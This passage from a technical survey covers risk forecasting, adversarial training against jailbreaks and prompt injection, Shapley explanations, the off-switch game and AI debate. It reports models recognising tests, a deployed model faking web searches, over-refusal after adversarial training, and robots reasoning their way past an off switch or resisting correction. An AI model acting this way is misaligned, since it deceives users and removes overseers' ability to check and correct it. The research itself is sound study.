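For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 9 million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 3,000. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −ln p has halved from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 produces a harmful answer once in 55 tries, and the worst in 100,000 once in 7. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have found no harmful answers.

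In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Anthropic models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In 72 percent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

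Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment with sampled answers had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but it required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request misses much of the risk. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests.

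They use importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of one. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's parameters. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead concentrates the tests on the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, and corrects for that choice in a similar way.

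Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk on unseen requests. The test was fairly easy because they had randomly split reworded versions of the same requests between the test set and the simulated deployment, and the deployment was little more than twice as large as the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method underestimates risk when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. This also happens when the scores rise faster than a straight line.

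Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores lie near a line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to guard a password, but only by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that this training may lower the measured risk without making the model safer, for example if the model leaks the password later in its reply. No developer is publicly known to have based a release decision on an extreme value forecast.

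### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, gives a guarantee about the next prediction. Instead of one answer, the program returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. For a classifier, it works like this:

1. Set aside n examples with known labels that the classifier did not train on.
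2. Score each one by how badly the classifier did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th score. The method assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it falls within the first 950 at least 95 percent of the time. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one returns longer lists.

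Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate only on average over all inputs. A system that reads X-rays could meet the guarantee while including the right diagnosis 99 percent of the time for common diseases and 60 percent of the time for a rare one. Like the rule of three, the method also needs a lot of data to bound rare errors. For an error rate of one in a million, it needs about a million examples, and with fewer it has to return every possible label.

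The Washington Post has used conformal prediction to put ranges around its election-night vote estimates. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind used it for robots that plan with a language model. The method narrows the robot's options to a set of likely actions. If more than one remains, for example because there are two bowls on the table, the robot asks a person which one to use. Several open-source libraries, such as MAPIE, implement the method, so researchers at least have maintained tools for it.

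### Two safeguards that fail together

Engineers can also combine imperfect parts. If a filter misses 1 attack in 100 and a second filter independently misses 1 in 100, both miss only 1 in 10,000. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the first filter misses 1 in 100 attacks and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 1 in 200. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 1 in 100.

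In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students and programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and people working separately made mistakes in the same places.

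Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is very high, experiments cannot justify assuming that two programs fail independently. Engineers would need as many tests to show that the two programs almost never fail together as to show that a single program meets the same reliability target.

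Language models have even more in common than those programmers, because they are trained on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. These similarities are a problem for developers who use one model to monitor another.

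These studies used exam questions and similar tasks, so they do not measure how often two safety filters miss the same attack. But they are a reason to measure the combined miss rate directly instead of multiplying the filters' separate miss rates. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make unreliable models dependable through redundancy and consensus, an idea from manufacturing. The same caution applies there, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

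### Recognisable tests and chosen inputs

All these calculations assume that tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts to classify as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real conversations.

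A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. But if one did, and it recognised 99 percent of them, only 30 of 3,000 tests without a failure would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. Transcripts made this way looked much more like real use. The team predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways and compared the predictions with what happened after release. Predicted and actual rates over three releases were strongly correlated, but for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the same rates as the previous model. The worst forecast was for a kind of deception in which the model uses its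 browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers blame most of the large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which they have since fixed. Even a perfect simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

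Attackers also break the assumption, because they search for inputs that cause failures, as with adversarial examples. Once an attacker publishes a prompt that works, others can reuse it, however rare it is in ordinary use. Exchangeability fails too, so conformal prediction loses its guarantee. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers out of their forecasts. A developer who expects attackers learns more from measuring how much time and skill it takes to find a prompt that works.

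## Adversarial training and Shapley values

In adversarial training, a developer looks for the inputs an attacker could use to make a model fail, and trains the model on them first. This treats robustness as a game between an attacker and the model. Engineers also use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff, to explain predictions. Each method comes with a theorem or a guarantee whose conditions are hard to meet in practice.

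### Training on the worst allowed input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the game as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with label y, E is the average over images, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. In the inner step, the attacker picks the allowed change δ that most raises the current network's loss. In the outer step, training adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the changed images. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the attacker has to search again.

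Adversarial training is a zero-sum game, because the attacker gains whatever the network loses. Its min-max formula is also used in robust optimisation, where a planner picks the decision with the best worst case, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. If the average loss stays close to zero even when the attacker chooses the most damaging allowed change to each input, hardly any allowed change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

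That guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute quickly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeating the method that altered the panda image. Their program starts from a random allowed change, takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

### What the search can miss

Such a search ends at a peak in the loss, but not necessarily the highest one. With two possible labels, a network gets an image wrong once its loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. If the search stops at a peak of 0.4 while another peak reaches 2, the tester counts the image as safe when it isn't. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, while the share of images a verifier proves safe is a lower limit.

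Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient searches on these networks seldom miss inputs with much higher loss, though the researchers acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. Some other defences look robust mainly because they shape the loss so that its gradient doesn't guide a search to adversarial inputs, which a different search method can still find.

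The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how often defences prove weaker than first reported. It tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. One network scored 71.28 percent on the standard test and 64.20 percent against a better attack. Another fell from 75.28 to 73.10 percent and lost first place. Four published defences on the list have accuracies below 1.5 percent under attack, and two of those appeared at leading conferences.

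### Robust accuracy and its price

The table gives RobustBench's figures, as of April 2026, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
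| Best entry from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training clearly works, but progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four. The leading network needed 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. It still fails on more than a quarter of images after changes that most people would hardly notice. No leaderboard entry dates from after 2024, either because progress stalled or researchers stopped submitting.

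The true figures may be lower still. One exception is a RobustBench network trained to be easy to verify. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64 percent, and proofs guarantee at least 32.24 percent, so the true figure can be at most 0.4 percentage points lower. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73 percent.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. If the attack takes ten steps per image, each update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

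Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others barely change.

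Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely report this gap, so a company cannot tell how much performance the protection would take away on ordinary inputs, a loss it would bear even if nobody ever attacked.

### Automated attackers for language models

For language models, where no limit like 8/255 applies, developers replace the gradient search with a second language model that writes attacks. Training rewards the attacker when an attack succeeds and the defending model when it resists the attack, and both improve over many rounds.

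*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies this game with a separate model that scores each reply between −1 and 1, with harmful replies below zero and plain refusals at exactly zero. The paper proves that at equilibrium, no prompt can produce a reply that scores below zero. If one did, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing.

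The theorem covers only harm that the judge detects, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. The theorem also allows a useless model. If the attacker always sends a request that deserves a refusal and the defender refuses everything, they are at equilibrium, because the defender cannot score higher and the attacker cannot push the score below zero with any other prompt.

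Something close to this can happen in practice. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier form of adversarial training cut the share of harmless requests that a Llama model answered from 92.4 to 0.4 percent. Their own method also sends the defender harmless requests that look suspicious and penalises it for refusing them. The Llama model trained this way answered about 95 percent of harmless requests.

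In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and training an attacker. The table compares the results with those of two other methods. WildJailbreak and XSTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defender's training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
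|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer model, but that model refused about one in nine of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before training. The size of this increase depends on the method and the test. AdvGame gave more protection with fewer refusals on WildJailbreak, yet refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. Small differences between methods mean little here, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the two other methods from an earlier paper, and Liu and colleagues report that their version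 of the same model answered 96.0 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, not 82.8 percent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker settled on a narrow range of approaches, so the inner step of the original formula explored only a small part of S. That may explain why the defender still failed on 24 percent of an older collection of attacks written by people.

### Adversarial training at OpenAI

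Developers can avoid relying on an unreliable judge by training a model on rules that a program can check. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as never revealing a certain PIN, whatever a user writes. An attacker model tried messages on GPT-5-Mini and revised them after each failure. After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 88.2 percent of attacks by human testers, up from 63.8 percent.

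The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden. The score for avoiding wrong refusals rose from 79 to 100 percent on a test similar to the training tasks, but fell from 91 to 90 percent on an outside test. The model's chat answers also beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, slightly less often, in 66 percent of comparisons instead of 71 percent.

OpenAI then applied the approach to a deployed product, using attacks from a specialised attacker model to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this attacker, which specialises in prompt injection and was trained with about as much computing as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It practised against many defenders at once, because an attacker with a single opponent tended to repeat one kind of attack.

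In a test on scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. The model did less well on some of the hardest material, resisting just over 50 to 89 percent of the time on attacks and task types that the team had deliberately held back. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a failure rate of 0.05 percent on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding text in a file or web page. The model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would resist a new attacker. An attacker who can automate thousands of attempts may also find a success rate of 1 in 2,000 sufficient.

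OpenAI says it found no increase in wrong refusals in its tests but publishes no figures. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". All these results come from tests, and nobody has published a comparison of successful attacks on customers before and after such training.

### Sharing out a prediction

A bank that uses a model to assess loans may need to explain why it refused a particular applicant. One way is to use the Shapley value, which treats the applicant's features, such as income and age, as players in a game who together produced the model's output.

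Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced the rule in 1953 for groups whose members earn something together. Let v(S) be what a group S would earn without the others. He set out four axioms for a fair division:

- The shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
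- If the players play two games and add the payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For player i in a game with n players, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

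where the sum runs over all groups S without player i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

Suppose a program outputs 1, approving a loan, if the applicant has both a job and collateral, and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0, and the second contributes 1. Each feature's average contribution over the two possible orders is therefore 0.5.

Two features give four groups to evaluate, and each additional feature doubles that number. Thirty features give more than a billion groups, and evaluating one group may take many runs of the model.

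SHAP, a free software library that grew out of a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, makes Shapley values practical to calculate. Its general method, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of feature groups and fits a linear equation that predicts the output from which features are present. If the fit included every group and gave each the right weight, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values, so a sample gives an estimate. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending and fraud detection, Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

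### Banks, cloud services and regulators

Amazon and Google both offer Shapley-based explanations in their cloud services. In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about 50 people at around 30 organisations that used or planned to use explanation methods. They found that most explanations in use went to engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models, rather than to the people affected by the models' decisions.

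In 2019, Bank of England researchers used a Shapley-based method to examine a model that predicts mortgage defaults. American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, which creates demand for such tools, but the law does not require Shapley values. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that such explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

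### Filling in absent features

Computing Shapley values involves leaving features out, as a player can be left out of a game, but most models need a value for every feature. The program therefore has to fill in the missing values, and the result depends on how it does so.

In the loan example, an absent feature counted as missing. The shares change if the program instead fills it in with values from other applicants, 90 percent of whom have a job and 10 percent of whom have collateral, independently of each other. The average output is then 0.09, so the two features share the remaining 0.91. The job raises the average from 0.09 to 0.10 if it is added first, and from 0.90 to 1 if it is added second. Its share is the average of these two increases, 0.055, and the collateral gets 0.855. The two shares are no longer equal, although the model and the applicant are the same as before.

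When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how the program fills in absent features. Suppose a model's output is 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones, half the applicants have high incomes, and the data include an exact copy of the income column that the model ignores. For an applicant with a high income, the Shapley values add up to 0.5, the output of 1 minus the average output. If the program fills in each absent feature independently, income gets all of it. If it uses only values that fit the known features, income can be inferred from the copy, and each column gets 0.25. The first method tests the model on combinations that never occur, while the second gives credit to a column that the model never uses.

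Shapley's proof that only one rule is fair therefore applies after somebody has chosen the payoffs, and different choices give different answers. Hugh Chen, Lundberg and colleagues replied in 2020 that the right choice depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know what the model uses. A biologist who wants to know which measurements carry information may prefer the other method. This is a good defence of analysts who choose carefully, but many reports show the values without saying how the program filled in the missing inputs.

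Unrealistic combinations of feature values also create a security problem. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a discriminatory model can detect these artificial inputs and give unbiased outputs on them, so that SHAP's explanation hides the discrimination. An auditor who relies on the explanation is therefore assuming that nobody designed the model to fool SHAP.

### Credit for irrelevant features

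Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are calculated exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they ask whether an irrelevant feature can receive credit while a relevant one gets none.

A small example shows that it can. A program returns 1 whenever feature A is 1. When A is 0, it returns 4 if feature B is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input A = 1, B = 0, the program returns 1, and A = 1 alone guarantees that output. B is irrelevant because changing it has no effect while A is 1, and because B = 0 alone does not guarantee an output of 1.

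If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1.5. Learning A first lowers the average to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning A after B raises it from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Learning B first changes the average by −1, and learning it after A changes nothing, so B's Shapley value is −0.5.

This example needs an output of 4, but the problem also affects programs that only answer yes or no. Huang and Marques-Silva's follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in such programs, whatever the number of variables. They warn that this could mislead people about what caused a decision.

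Defenders can reply that Shapley values measure something different, how far each feature moves the average output, and that B = 0 does affect the average because it rules out the output of 4. The calculation is correct, but a rejected applicant who sees a ranked list of features will probably take the top one as the reason for the decision. The proof also shows only that the problem can happen, so how often it arises in the models companies use remains unclear.

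One remedy is to keep Shapley's rule but change the payoff. In later work, Marques-Silva and colleagues gave a group of features a payoff of 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. But checking whether a group guarantees a prediction is a verification problem, so it becomes difficult for large neural networks.

### Studies with users

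An imperfect explanation may still help people make better decisions. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations and tried to predict dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. The researchers estimated that anaesthetists who normally predict 15 percent of these events would predict 30 percent with a model and its explanations. But the anaesthetists saw the model's risk estimate and explanation together, so the study does not show how much the explanation contributed.

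In 2019, Hilde Weerts and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a model's alerts were correct. Some saw SHAP explanations in addition to the model's confidence score. The explanations made no significant difference to how well participants did.

Specialists can misread the explanations too. In a 2020 study of data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, and some used the charts to explain away suspicious results that should have made them check the data.

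## Assistance games and debate

Assistance games and debate are proposals that use game theory to shape a model's goal, whereas adversarial training takes the goal as given and makes the model harder to fool. In an assistance game, the machine starts without an exact specification of its goal and has to learn it from a person. In debate, a model is rewarded for convincing a judge while a second model argues against it.

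### A reward only the human knows

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined assistance games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. If someone puts flour and eggs on the counter, for example, the robot raises the probability of the values of θ that reward baking. Because the players share one reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

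When developers train a model on human ratings, the model can increase its reward by misleading the raters. In an assistance game, misleading the human doesn't increase the reward, because the reward depends on θ and not on what the human believes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

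Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · (−10) = 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who knows the true value allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working and letting the human decide, although nobody programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

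The incentive disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and the slightest chance of a human mistake makes acting better. Let q be the robot's probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the human makes the wrong choice. Acting is then worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10e, so waiting beats acting only if

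1 − q > e.

The robot defers only while it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 6. With q = 0.95, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the robot bypasses the human. Bypassing the human can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

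Too much uncertainty causes the opposite problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot asks for permission so often that it is of little use.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that learns from people becomes less uncertain over time, so 1 − q may fall below e. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference, because once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no reason left to defer to them. If q reaches 0.99 while e stays at 0.1, seeing the human reach for the switch lowers the robot's probability that the action is good only to 92 percent.

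Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch can be useful even if the robot knows the human's preferences exactly, because the human may know some fact about the world that the robot lacks. This is a reason to doubt the argument that a robot that has learned what people want can safely ignore the switch because it will do what they want anyway.

The reply does not cover a robot that is certain and wrong. A robot can only learn values of θ that its designers included among the possibilities. If they left out something people care about, more observation may make the robot confident in the best of the wrong options, and it will then resist correction when correction matters most. Designers could include many more possibilities, but nobody knows how to write down a set that is sure to contain the truth. The theorem shows that a robot can defer because it is uncertain, but does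 not show that it will stay uncertain.

Theorists are still developing the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the human and the robot take turns.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Early experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which kind of fruit to collect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each wrong one loses a point.

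A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. Its search method, adapted from the superhuman Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

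In one test, a simulated person working alone completed 70.8 percent of the house with 200 block changes. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8 percent, and the simulated person made 158 changes. The assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with at most 7 percent for versions of the standard method. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest.

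These results concern helpfulness and don't test deference, because the game has no off switch. The method also needs a good model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on recordings of five people building houses, but people's requests to a chatbot vary far more than house building does.

There is no public evidence that any product was trained this way. Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how it might work for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. But the judge would then stand in for θ, and the assistant could learn to fool the judge. Debate is meant to address this problem.

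### Why a weak judge might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge. Each model gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the question by checking this point, without comparing every possible holiday.

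A result from complexity theory shows how far this could go. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alice should win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. With a single statement from Alice and no reply, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

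For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are really 25. Bob asks her to split the total between the lower and upper halves. If she correctly says that 15 are below 50, she has to claim 11 for the upper half, which has only 10. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven splits she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime. For a trillion numbers, 40 splits are enough. Bob chooses which half to examine, whereas in the interactive proofs behind zero-knowledge systems, the verifier exposes a false claim by asking random questions.

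The judge may also need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing this takes, and that the judge applies H without error. Real models have limited computing power, and people make mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only".

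### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits on both debaters' computing power. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can work out which. If Bob has to attack a single step, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one, so Alice usually wins. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020.

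Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step and instead gives each step a probability of being true, here 99 percent. Alice, the prover, then chooses the step whose probability she thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues there. She doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't exploit Bob's ignorance. Together, Bob's probabilities imply that about one step is false, which is enough reason to doubt the conclusion.

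The remedy can also weaken honest arguments. If an honest argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and Bob gives each an independent 99 percent probability, the conclusion has a probability of only 37 percent. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

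The protocol did poorly in an early test. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator from a language model with 1 billion parameters, using questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not reach the equilibrium described by the theory, and that the model's small size is not the only reason. But they tested only a small model, and its estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so larger models may do better.

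### Experiments with judges

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This was an easy case, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about its brightness.

Later researchers tested debate on text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent for model judges and from 60 to 88 percent for human judges. Much of the gain may have come from the debaters quoting the hidden story. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from the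 judge. There, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends the solution without a critic. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

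| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

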